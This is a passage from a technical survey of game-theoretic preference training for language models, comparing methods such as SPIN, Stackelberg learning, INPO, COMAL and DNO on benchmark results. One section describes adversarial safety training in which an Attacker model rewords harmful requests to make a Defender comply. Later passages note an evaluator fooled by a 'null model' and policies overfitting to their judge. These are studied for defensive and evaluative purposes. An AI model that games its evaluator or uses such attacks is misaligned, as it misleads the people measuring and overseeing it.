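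The design closely resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here, though, the reward model must also fit the human comparisons, so the policy can improve on the gold responses. The policy can guarantee a gap of zero by copying them, and a larger gap by giving responses that score higher under every reward model consistent with those comparisons.

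Cheng and colleagues found that the method improved several existing training methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. But the reward model learns from pairs in which the gold response is always labeled the winner, which is wrong when the policy's response is better. The reward model also gives each response a single score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. Because the scores keep changing, a rise in the policy's average score doesn't show that the policy has improved.

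### SPIN: telling human text from the model's own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the reward model and the human comparisons. It needs only prompts with human-written responses, the same data as supervised fine-tuning. The players are two successive versions of one model. The old version, $\pi_t$, writes a response $y'$ to each prompt, and the new version, $\pi$, learns to tell it from the human response $y$. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, list the SPIN loss beside those of its relatives. With the logistic function it is

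$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the old version as the reference and the human response always as the winner. The log-ratio is the detector's score for the same reason it is a reward in DPO. The new version is therefore both the detector and the next generator, so SPIN has no separate discriminator to train.

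The method stops working once the two kinds of text match. Call the expression in the large brackets $d$. If the old version already writes exactly as people do, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so every pair is equally likely in either order. The average loss over the two orders is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$, where the new version equals the old one. The human data therefore set a ceiling on what SPIN can learn.

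The labels can also be wrong before the model reaches that ceiling. If the model writes a better answer than the person did, the loss still lowers that answer's probability. In the practical DNO experiments, a similar rule that always counted the teacher's response as better lowered the length-controlled win rate. A preference judge avoids this particular ceiling because it can prefer a model's response to the human one.

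Chen, Deng and colleagues report that SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of benchmarks, from 58.14 to 63.16. Later rounds added less and less, as expected from the argument above.

### A second mover

In the standard game the two policies respond at the same time. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have them take turns. A Leader, $\pi$, answers the prompt. A Follower, $\omega$, then reads both the prompt and the Leader's answer and writes another. The judge compares the two, and each player wants its own response to win:

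$$\max_\pi \min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] + \tau_F D_{\text{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}}) - \tau_L D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Each player has its own penalty, with strength $\tau_L$ for the Leader and $\tau_F$ for the Follower. If both penalties are positive and the Leader's reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, the game has exactly one solution, called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

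Moving second makes the Follower's task much simpler. For any answer $y$ it might see, its best reply is

$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y) \;\propto\; \omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y'\succ y\mid x)/\tau_F\big)$$

The best reply to a given answer never changes, because the Leader's policy doesn't appear in this formula. In ordinary self-play, the best reply changes whenever the opponent changes, which is why the policies can cycle.

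If the Follower always gives its best reply, the Leader's problem becomes reward maximisation again. Without penalties, the reward for a response is its win rate against the strongest reply to it. In the three-response example from earlier, these worst-case win rates are 38.3% for $y_1$ and 30.8% for each of $y_2$ and $y_3$. The Leader therefore always gives $y_1$, and the Follower beats it with $y_2$ 61.7% of the time. Randomising wouldn't help the Leader, because the Follower sees its response before replying. Pásztor and colleagues consider the Leader's fixed choice an advantage where users need consistent answers, since a Nash policy has to randomise when there is no majority winner.

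The Leader gives up some guarantees in exchange. It still always chooses a Condorcet winning response if one exists, since no reply beats such a response more than half the time, but it is not Smith consistent. In the earlier example, three responses form a cycle with 90% wins, and a fourth wins 49% of the time against each of them. The worst-case win rate is 10% for each response in the cycle and 49% for the fourth, so the Leader chooses the fourth, although a majority prefers each of the others to it. The Nash equilibrium assigns the fourth response zero probability.

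Pásztor and colleagues train both players at once by gradient steps, with larger steps for the Follower. The Leader's training depends on how its answers fare against a good reply, so a Follower that has fallen behind gives it the wrong signal. In their smaller experiment, they tested step-size ratios of 1, 5 and 10 and chose 5. The convergence theory covers only the average of the policies produced during training, and whether the final policy converges is still an open problem for this game. One model can play both roles if, as the Follower, it receives the prompt, the first answer and an instruction to improve that answer.

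The Follower remains useful after training because it has practised writing something people prefer to a given response, which is what revision requires. It can revise responses, including its own revisions, without a judge. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three equally common types of user whose preferences form a cycle. A user who draws repeatedly from the Nash policy has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite within two draws and a 70% chance within three. If the Leader answers first and the Follower then revises, the chances are 67% and 100%, because each revision moves one step around the cycle.

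The advantage in this example comes entirely from not repeating an answer, so a Nash policy that never repeated itself would do equally well. Without a cycle, the exact Follower may not help. If one response beats every other by majority, the Follower's best reply is to repeat it, and a user who dislikes it gets no alternative.

Pásztor and colleagues fitted a preference model to HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 human-annotated dialogues, and fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters. They compared the results with those of Nash-MD-PG and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method from the RLHF family. The table gives win rates computed with the preference model.

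| | against the untrained model | against RLOO | against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower, revising the Leader's answer | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Follower, revising the rival's own answer | 80.3% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The Leader ties with Nash-MD-PG, and the Follower beats both, winning against the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time. Asking a model to improve an answer doesn't achieve this without the Follower's training. When the other models received the same instruction, Nash-MD-PG's revisions beat its own first answers 49.3% of the time, and RLOO's did so 40.3%.

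But the last two rows of the table are almost identical. The Follower did about as well against a rival's answer it had never seen as against one it was revising. It seems to have learned to write better answers in general rather than replies aimed at the particular answer it is given, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that it moves around preference cycles. The evaluation also uses the preference model that training optimised against, which favours any method that exploits that model's errors.

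A larger run started from the 8-billion-parameter supervised version of Tülu 3 and used a 70-billion-parameter judge. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower, compared with 33.4% for the published DPO version of the same model. The DPO version had the highest raw win rate, at 40.2% against 25.6% for the Leader and 34.5% for the Follower, so the ranking depends on the length correction. The Follower also became worse at following instructions that a program can check, and its score on the IFEval benchmark fell from 67.5% before training to 61.9%. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the Follower's longer prompt caused the drop, since the starting model scored only 59.9% when it took the Follower's role.

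### Many opponents

A policy trained against one opponent can become good at beating that opponent and little else. Wu and colleagues propose a game with $n$ policies, in which each is trained to write responses preferred to the others', subject to a KL penalty. As in the two-player game, no player can gain by changing strategy alone at a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium guarantees less when there are more than two players. In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures at least its equilibrium value whatever the opponent does, whereas with three players it may do worse if the other two change together.

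The meaning also depends on how winning is defined. Suppose the payoff is a response's average win rate in pairwise comparisons with the other players' responses. If all players use the same policy, each faces $n-1$ copies of it, and the average win rate against them equals the win rate against one copy. The condition for equilibrium is therefore the same as in the two-player game. Adding players may change how an algorithm reaches the equilibrium in which everyone plays the same policy, but it doesn't change that equilibrium.

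If a person instead picks one favourite from the whole group, the equilibrium can change. In the earlier example, three of five labelers rank the responses $y_3, y_1, y_2$ and the other two rank them $y_1, y_2, y_3$. With two players, both always give $y_3$. If three players all give $y_3$, each is picked a third of the time, but a player who switches to $y_1$ is picked by the two minority labelers, or 40% of the time. The symmetric equilibrium of the three-player game gives $y_3$ 80% of the time and $y_1$ 20%, so a contest of this kind would serve minorities that the two-player game ignores.

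Wu and colleagues define their payoff as a comparison with the whole group, but they derive their update from average win rates over pairs. If all the players start from the same policy, they stay identical, and the update becomes SPO's multiplicative-weights update. Their convergence guarantee, like SPO's, covers the average policy. The theory therefore adds little to that of two-player self-play.

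The practical method differs more from self-play. In its time-dependent version the opponents are the policy's own past checkpoints. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, they combine into a single blend:

$$\bar\pi(y) \;\propto\; \prod_j \pi_{t-j}(y)^{\lambda_j}$$

Here $\pi_{t-j}$ is the checkpoint from $j$ rounds ago and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. The loss then compares $\log\big(\pi(y_w)/\bar\pi(y_w)\big) - \log\big(\pi(y_l)/\bar\pi(y_l)\big)$ with a target gap. The current policy writes both responses in every pair, so the judge never compares its responses with those of the checkpoints. The checkpoints act as extra reference policies, and the new policy stays near their blend. If each reference policy counts as a player, DPO is a two-player game and INPO, which has two reference policies, is a three-player game. Wu and colleagues also describe a version whose opponents are other language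 models, and they compare it to distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its teachers. In this version too, the policy learns to resemble its opponents rather than compete with them.

In another version, each policy has its own reward model. The policy generates pairs of responses, its reward model labels them, and the other policies serve as the anchors. The payoffs no longer have a fixed total, so the convergence proof doesn't apply, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. At an equilibrium, no policy can do better under its own reward model while the others stay fixed. This doesn't guarantee a win rate of one half, because the players don't share a judge. Training also produces several policies, so somebody has to choose which to deploy.

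Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds and had GPT-5-mini judge the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Past checkpoints as opponents | 57.3% | 52.3% |
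| One reward model per policy (three policies) | 56.0–59.6% | 50.3–51.2% |

The time-dependent version scored 53.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with one player, 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four, so the fourth player added almost nothing. In repeated runs, its lead over INPO was about 1 point with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with an older GPT-4.

Part of that lead may come from tuning. Wu and colleagues searched over the checkpoint weights and the reward scale for their method, but ran INPO with its published settings. Reward models supplied all the preferences, so each player's labels fitted a single scale. Any benefit from more players in these runs came from steadier training or from combining several reward models, not from handling cycles better.

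### An opponent that writes the prompts

In safety training, the natural opponent is a user who tries to make the model misbehave. Developers often alternate between training an attacking model and training the main model to resist it. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train both models at the same time. Their team includes Munos, who worked on the original NLHF paper.

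The players are an Attacker and a Defender, which are separate language models. The Attacker moves first. It receives a request that is either harmful or harmless and rewords it without changing its meaning. The Defender sees only the reworded prompt and answers it. The payoffs depend on the original request:

| Original request | The Defender gains from | The Attacker gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A helpful answer | A deflection |
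| Harmful | A deflection towards safe, related information | Compliance |

Including harmless requests prevents the Defender from succeeding by refusing everything. The payoffs are deliberately not exact opposites, because if the Attacker gained whenever the Defender lost, it could win by making the Defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that this would make the Attacker's task too easy and leave the Defender poorly trained.

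For each request, the Attacker writes two prompts and the Defender answers each twice. A judge picks the better of the two answers to each prompt, which trains the Defender. It then compares the two winning answers by the Attacker's standard, which trains the Attacker. A prompt that changes the meaning of the request loses to one that doesn't. Paulus and colleagues use pairwise judging because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at giving accurate scores. However, their main loss is DPO's, so it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, though they also derive a version without it.

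Using separate models for attack and defense avoids a conflict of aims, because a model that writes effective attacks on request is itself unsafe. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, used one model for both roles, gave the roles opposite payoffs, and used numerical scores.

The game resembles the Stackelberg design because the Defender sees the prompt before it replies. Paulus and colleagues argue that the best reply to each prompt therefore doesn't depend on the Attacker's policy, and that the game has a single equilibrium if each player can set its probabilities freely. This holds only if the prompt reveals which kind of request it came from. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply would depend on how often the Attacker used it for each, and the Attacker is rewarded for creating this confusion. The rule against changing the request's meaning limits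 the problem, but a model that can't always identify the intent may still face it.

Paulus and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often against the trained Defender, which preserved or improved the original model's usefulness. They also report that it achieved the best result so far on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and resisted adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. Drawing the training responses from a moving average of past models made training more stable than using only the current ones. The trained Attacker can also test other models for weaknesses.

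### Equilibrium at generation time

All of these designs change the model's parameters. Hosseini and colleagues ask whether that is necessary, partly because many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that doesn't let outsiders retrain them. For each prompt, their method, Best-of-Nash, draws $N$ responses from the unmodified model, has the judge compare every pair, and computes the exact equilibrium of the resulting $N$-by-$N$ game with linear programming. It then picks one of the responses at random, using the equilibrium probabilities. The familiar alternative, best-of-$N$ sampling, returns the response that a reward model scores highest.

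The method can choose only among the responses it has drawn. In the three-response example, if the base model is equally likely to give each response, eight draws include all three 88% of the time, and the method then finds the correct equilibrium. If $y_3$ is missing, the method always gives $y_2$, which $y_3$ beats 69.2% of the time.

The performance bound mentioned earlier combines the judge's error with the base model's coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of the base model's responses, and let $C$ measure coverage. The definition of $C$ works out to one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If

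$$N \ge 4\,C\,\log(2/\varepsilon)$$

then the duality gap is at most $3\varepsilon C$. With $C = 3$ and a judge that is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, 45 samples guarantee a gap of at most 0.45.

For a real language model the bound is too loose to be useful. The gap can never exceed 1, so with the same judge the bound is informative only if every possible response has a probability above 15%, which allows at most six responses. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method with the same information can do essentially better in the worst case. This is because a rival may specialise in a response the base model almost never gives, where the judge's error may be far larger than its average.

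They offer a second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, which replaces the linear program with repeated small updates over the same $N$ responses. It has a slightly weaker bound, $5\varepsilon C$, and takes less computation once the comparisons are made. But both algorithms need the same pairwise comparisons, which take much more computation than solving the linear program.

In experiments on three preference datasets, both algorithms did much better than the supervised model they sampled from. On one of them, the summarisation dataset TLDR, they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. So selection can sometimes replace fine-tuning when the base model gives good responses often enough. Selection can't help when the sample contains no good responses to a prompt, but repeated training can make such responses more common with each round.

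Fine-tuning also takes fewer judge calls than Best-of-Nash if many people use the model. The practical DNO run described earlier made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, and the student then answered prompts without a judge. Best-of-Nash would make about that many calls after 63 prompts with 64 samples each, or after 4,500 prompts with eight. The Stackelberg Follower falls between the two because it needs training but then improves an answer with one extra generation and no judge.

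## Evidence: are the outputs preferred?

Real training stops well short of an exact equilibrium, so only experiments can show whether the game produces better responses. Most of the experiments use language models to judge the responses, and only some give the game and reward-model methods the same data and number of training rounds.

### The first test: summarising Reddit posts

Munos and colleagues ran the first comparison on the summarisation data that Stiennon and colleagues collected for RLHF. They trained a pairwise judge and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. On test pairs with clear human preferences, the judge's accuracy peaked at about 78% and the reward model's at about 76%. They then trained an RLHF policy against the reward model and several game policies against the judge, each for 10,000 steps from the same supervised model.

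A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the resulting summaries. It made 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows how the Nash-MD policies did against RLHF. The Nash-MD policies differ from one another only in the training opponent, which mixes the current policy with the starting model.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF (PaLM 2) | Payoff against RLHF (training judge, with KL penalty) |
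|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The best of the twelve game policies beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, but this figure probably overstates the method's advantage, since it is the highest of twelve results, all against a single RLHF policy. The four mixtures with weights from 0.125 to 0.5 averaged 54.5%. Neighbouring settings also differ by more than the margin of error, so a second set of training runs might rank them differently.

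The policy in the last row was trained only to beat the starting model, and did so 94.3% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the judge and to that one opponent. The cap on win rates discussed earlier may be another reason, because a policy has little to gain once it nearly always beats a fixed opponent. The RLHF policy, whose reward has no such cap, beat the starting model 99.0% of the time.

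The game policies scored much higher under the training judge than under PaLM 2. Against RLHF, pure self-play had a payoff of 74.1% under the training judge but a win rate of 48.9% under PaLM 2. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the payoff also depends on how far each policy has moved from the starting model. But a policy trained against a judge will tend to score higher with that judge than with others.

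Munos and colleagues say they have not proved that one method is superior. They note that the judge and the reward model are different models of different quality, and that they did not tune the methods intensively. Still, the design is one of the fairer ones available, since both methods learned from the same human comparisons and trained for the same number of steps.

### Scores on general requests

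Later experiments train general assistants and mostly report AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark scores. The INPO and SPPO results in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who developed INPO and ran SPPO themselves. The COMAL results come from Liu and colleagues, and the DNO results come from Tsai and colleagues' re-implementation. The SPPO, INPO and DNO scores are length-controlled.

| Method | Starting model | Training judge | Evaluator | Baseline | Before | After | Reward-based rival with the same data and rounds |
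|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B, supervised | Pairwise judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0% | 32.8% | Yes: iterative DPO, 28.5% |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, supervised | Pairwise judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0% | 42.6% | Yes: iterative DPO, 28.5% |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, supervised | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0% | 37.6% | Yes: iterative DPO, 28.3% |
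| COMAL | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Two reward models | GPT-4 | Standard | 25.0% | 53.5% | No: DPO had one pass over the prompts, COMAL three |
| COMAL | Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | Two reward models | GPT-4 | Standard | 14.7% | 42.2% | No: same difference |
| Practical DNO | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 45.3% | No: DPO used older, fixed responses |
| Practical DNO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 18.4% | No: same difference |

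Every method improved on its starting model, but scores from different teams are not comparable, because the starting models, training judges and evaluators all differ.

### INPO and iterative DPO

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of the judge and the training loss. Every method started from the same supervised model and trained for three rounds, with new prompts in each. For each prompt, the INPO policy generated eight responses and was trained on the best and the worst. With a pairwise judge, a knockout tournament picked these two in 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

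The first figure in each cell is the AlpacaEval 2.0 score, and the second is the win rate on Arena-Hard:

| | Reward model as judge | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% / 24.2% | 28.5% / 29.6% |
| INPO | 37.6% / 34.7% | 42.6% / 37.8% |

Replacing the reward model with the pairwise judge helped in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. They also note that pairwise judges do better than reward models on RewardBench, and a more accurate judge could produce the same gains even if the preferences contained no cycles.

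Replacing DPO with INPO helped more, by 8.2 to 14.1 points. Cyclic preferences can't explain the improvement in the reward-model column, because a reward model's preferences contain no cycles, and without cycles or a penalty both approaches have the same solution. That improvement must come from something else, such as INPO's loss, the strength of its penalties or better tuning.

The penalty that keeps the model close to the original explains little of INPO's advantage over iterative DPO. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, INPO's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.6% to 35.4% with the reward model and from 42.6% to 41.6% with the pairwise judge. Both scores are still well above iterative DPO's. Without the penalty, INPO still has its squared loss, which has a fixed target, unlike DPO's loss.

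The experiment also departs from the theory. INPO's loss approximates a step of self-play only when it trains on random pairs from the current policy, but the experiment uses the best and worst of eight responses. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that the training recipe works than that it approaches the intended equilibrium.

### COMAL and a judge that cannot produce cycles

Liu and colleagues trained for much longer than most other teams. They divided about 60,000 prompts into six parts, used one part per round, and ran COMAL for 18 rounds, or three passes over the prompts. Their judge averages preferences from two reward models to imitate annotators who disagree. They then used the same judge to evaluate the final models on AlpacaEval's prompts.

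By that measure COMAL beat every rival. With Llama it won 78.6% of comparisons with DPO, 64.2% with INPO and 60.2% with iterative IPO. With Qwen it won 79.5%, 57.9% and 56.9% against the same three. Iterative IPO is also a game method, equivalent to INPO without the penalty for moving away from the original model, so DPO is the only rival of the three that relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

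Liu and colleagues motivate the method with cyclic preferences, but their judge cannot produce a cycle. Suppose the two reward models give response $y$ leads of $d_1$ and $d_2$ over response $y'$. The judge prefers $y$ when

$$\tfrac12\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\sigma(d_2) > \tfrac12$$

Since $1 - \sigma(d_2) = \sigma(-d_2)$, this is equivalent to $\sigma(d_1) > \sigma(-d_2)$, and so to $d_1 + d_2 > 0$. The judge therefore always prefers the response with the higher total score, which puts all responses in one order. The exact equilibrium always gives the response with the highest total, because that response beats every other. Maximising the sum of the two rewards has the same solution.

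COMAL's lead over the other game methods therefore comes from how it trains. In the Llama experiment, INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated quickly after the sixth round, so Liu and colleagues used the best checkpoints from those methods. COMAL's first six rounds were ordinary INPO. It then made the resulting policy its new reference, raised the penalty for moving away from the previous policy fifty-fold, and continued for twelve rounds. Liu and colleagues also ran INPO with the high penalty from the start, but they didn't run it with the same increase after round six, so we can't tell from the Llama result whether resetting the reference or raising the penalty kept training stable. The Qwen experiment is a cleaner comparison because every method used the same penalty and remained stable. COMAL's lead over INPO was smaller in that experiment.

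When GPT-4 evaluated the same models, most of COMAL's lead disappeared:

| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| DPO, one pass | 48.6 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 54.3 |
| INPO | 51.6 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| Iterative IPO | 50.6 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| COMAL | 53.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

Iterative IPO scored higher than COMAL in three of the four columns. But in Liu and colleagues' three-response simulation with a true preference cycle, iterative IPO moved away from the equilibrium and only COMAL reached it. Liu and colleagues object that Arena-Hard compares each model with one fixed baseline, while COMAL is designed to do well against any opponent. The objection is fair, and it means that the usual benchmarks can't measure the property that distinguishes COMAL from competing methods.

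### The independent test of DNO

Tsai and colleagues provide a rare check on practical DNO by a team that did not invent it. By their summary, the original work brought a seven-billion-parameter model to a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo, using six rounds and about ten times as many prompts as they did.

The new study used two opponents on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 from June 2023. GPT-4o was the evaluator in both cases. The win rates against the older GPT-4 are length-controlled.

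| Model | Against GPT-4o, length-controlled | Against GPT-4o, raw | Against older GPT-4 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| DPO on fixed data | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
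| Mistral 7B, before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| DNO, round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |
| DPO on fixed data | 7.1% | 5.9% | 23.3% | 1,465 |

Both models improved in every round against GPT-4o. By the third round, the Llama student won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even match. It also scored higher than the untrained Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 41.4%, though the two were never compared directly. Against the older GPT-4, Mistral stopped improving after the second round.

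Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. They chose the learning rate after the first round, and if they based that choice on the benchmark, the reported scores are somewhat too high. GPT-4o was the teacher, rater and final judge, and also an opponent on the benchmark.

The comparison with DPO is uneven because the DPO baseline was trained on responses that older models had written by 2023, while DNO was trained on the student's own responses and GPT-4o's. Tsai and colleagues also don't rank DNO against the other online methods. Their own versions of SPPO and online DPO ended slightly below the untrained Llama model, at 31.3% and 29.9%, but they searched over only two learning rates for these methods and draw no conclusions about them.

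Supervised training on the highest-rated of the older responses shows how much the data matter. Llama's score rose to 33.7% after three passes but fell to 24.0% after ten. The older responses were probably worse than what the model could already write, a problem that preference training on the model's own responses avoids.

### Where the gains come from

SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains on a preference dataset without a game and keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Tsai and colleagues cite a length-controlled score of 44.7% for it on the public AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, higher than INPO's 42.6%. But SimPO started from a stronger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scores 24.8%, while INPO started from a supervised model that scores 16.0%. SimPO gained 19.9 points and INPO 26.6, though a weaker starting model may also have more room to improve, so neither the final scores nor the gains show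 which method is better. SimPO's score does show that a small model can do very well on this benchmark without a game.

The COMAL experiments are more useful because every method started from the same model. One pass of DPO on the starting model's own responses achieved 83% of COMAL's total improvement on AlpacaEval with Llama and 73% with Qwen. On Arena-Hard, it achieved 59% with Llama and 79% with Qwen. A good judge, fresh responses and an ordinary loss were therefore enough for most of the improvement.

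Repeated sampling accounts for some of the rest. One-pass IPO and iterative IPO use the same loss, and the best iterative Llama checkpoint had trained on about as many prompts as the one-pass model. The main difference is that the iterative version sampled new responses after each sixth of the data. With Llama, the iterative version scored 1.9 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. With Qwen, the differences were 9.5 and 11.3 points, but the iterative version could train for up to three passes, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

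Two other studies that Tsai and colleagues cite agree that the source of the responses matters. One found that data coverage and quality did not fully explain why online training outperformed fixed-data training, and suggested that sampling from the current policy was the deciding factor. The other found that refreshing the responses only every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them continuously. Neither result depends on an equilibrium objective.

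A stronger annotator also helps. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as annotator, the Llama student's length-controlled score against GPT-4o fell from 45.3% to 40.1%, though the raw win rate hardly changed, at 47.5% compared with 48.3%. GPT-4o may give more accurate ratings, or it may score its own student higher when it acts as evaluator. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. In the ablations described earlier, removing the teacher's own responses lowered the student's length-controlled score by about 7 points, which also suggests that part of the gain comes from learning from a stronger model.

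Teams differ greatly in their estimates of what the game methods add beyond all this. INPO beat iterative DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval in its developers' experiment with a pairwise judge. It beat one-pass DPO by 3.0 in the COMAL experiments with Llama, and DPO by 1.7 in the multiplayer study on Gemma 2. SPPO trailed INPO by 9.8 points in the INPO paper but by only 0.1 in the Gemma 2 study. Differences this large suggest that the outcome depends heavily on who implements and tunes each method.

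None of these assistant experiments measured how often the training preferences formed cycles. Only the pairwise judge in the INPO paper could have produced cycles, and its effect on the scores may come from better accuracy rather than from cycles. A direct test would fit both a judge and a reward model to preferences with a known rate of cycles, and keep the starting model, prompts and number of rounds the same for both. The colour-naming experiment described earlier came close to this, but with only one prompt and one-word answers.

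### What an AlpacaEval score is worth

The benchmark has some connection to human opinion. Tsai and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled scores and the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses. But this figure applies to the benchmark's standard evaluator and baseline, and Tsai and colleagues changed both. A high correlation across many different models is also weak evidence that the benchmark would match human votes in close comparisons between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

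A much more worrying result is that a "null model", which gives every prompt the same response, designed to fool the evaluator, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. That is higher than any other score in this section. It shows that a response can win by a large margin without answering the question, even after the correction for length. Ordinary training is not a deliberate attack, so the result doesn't show that INPO or DNO exploits the evaluator.

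Preference leakage, an evaluator's bias towards models trained on data that it or a related model generated, is a more likely source of error in normal use. The measurements cited earlier come from other settings, so subtracting them from a score would not reliably correct it.

The DNO study is the most exposed to bias from overlap between training and evaluation. In each round, a GPT-4o response was the winner in 23% to 67% of the training pairs, so the student was partly learning to write like GPT-4o, which later evaluated it. The runs with other annotators reduce this overlap only at the rating step. GPT-4o still judged the final comparison, and Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's responses in those runs. The INPO experiment is less exposed because open models supplied the preferences and GPT-4 Turbo evaluated the results. The overlap is more direct in COMAL's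 main comparison, where the same judge was used for training and evaluation.

Small differences in win rate are unreliable even with a perfect evaluator. With 805 prompts, a raw win rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, according to Tsai and colleagues. If we treat two evaluations as independent, two models have to differ by about 5 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A paired analysis on the same prompts could detect smaller differences, but it wouldn't account for variation between training runs. The software reports a much smaller error for length-controlled scores, at most 0.26 points, but Tsai and colleagues explain that this figure measures how well the regression fits, not how much the score would change with different prompts.

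By this rough standard, INPO's lead over iterative DPO in its own paper is too large to be sampling noise, but COMAL's AlpacaEval leads over INPO, 1.9 points with Llama and 2.4 with Qwen, could be.

### Reasoning, knowledge and factual accuracy

Preference training can make a model more pleasant to read while damaging its other abilities, a cost often called the "alignment tax". Zhang and colleagues found little sign of it. They tested the models that had trained with the pairwise judge on six standard benchmarks:

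| Benchmark | Supervised model | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 35.2 | 37.3 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 30.2 | 29.8 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.6 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 53.4 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
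| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.4 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 80.8 |

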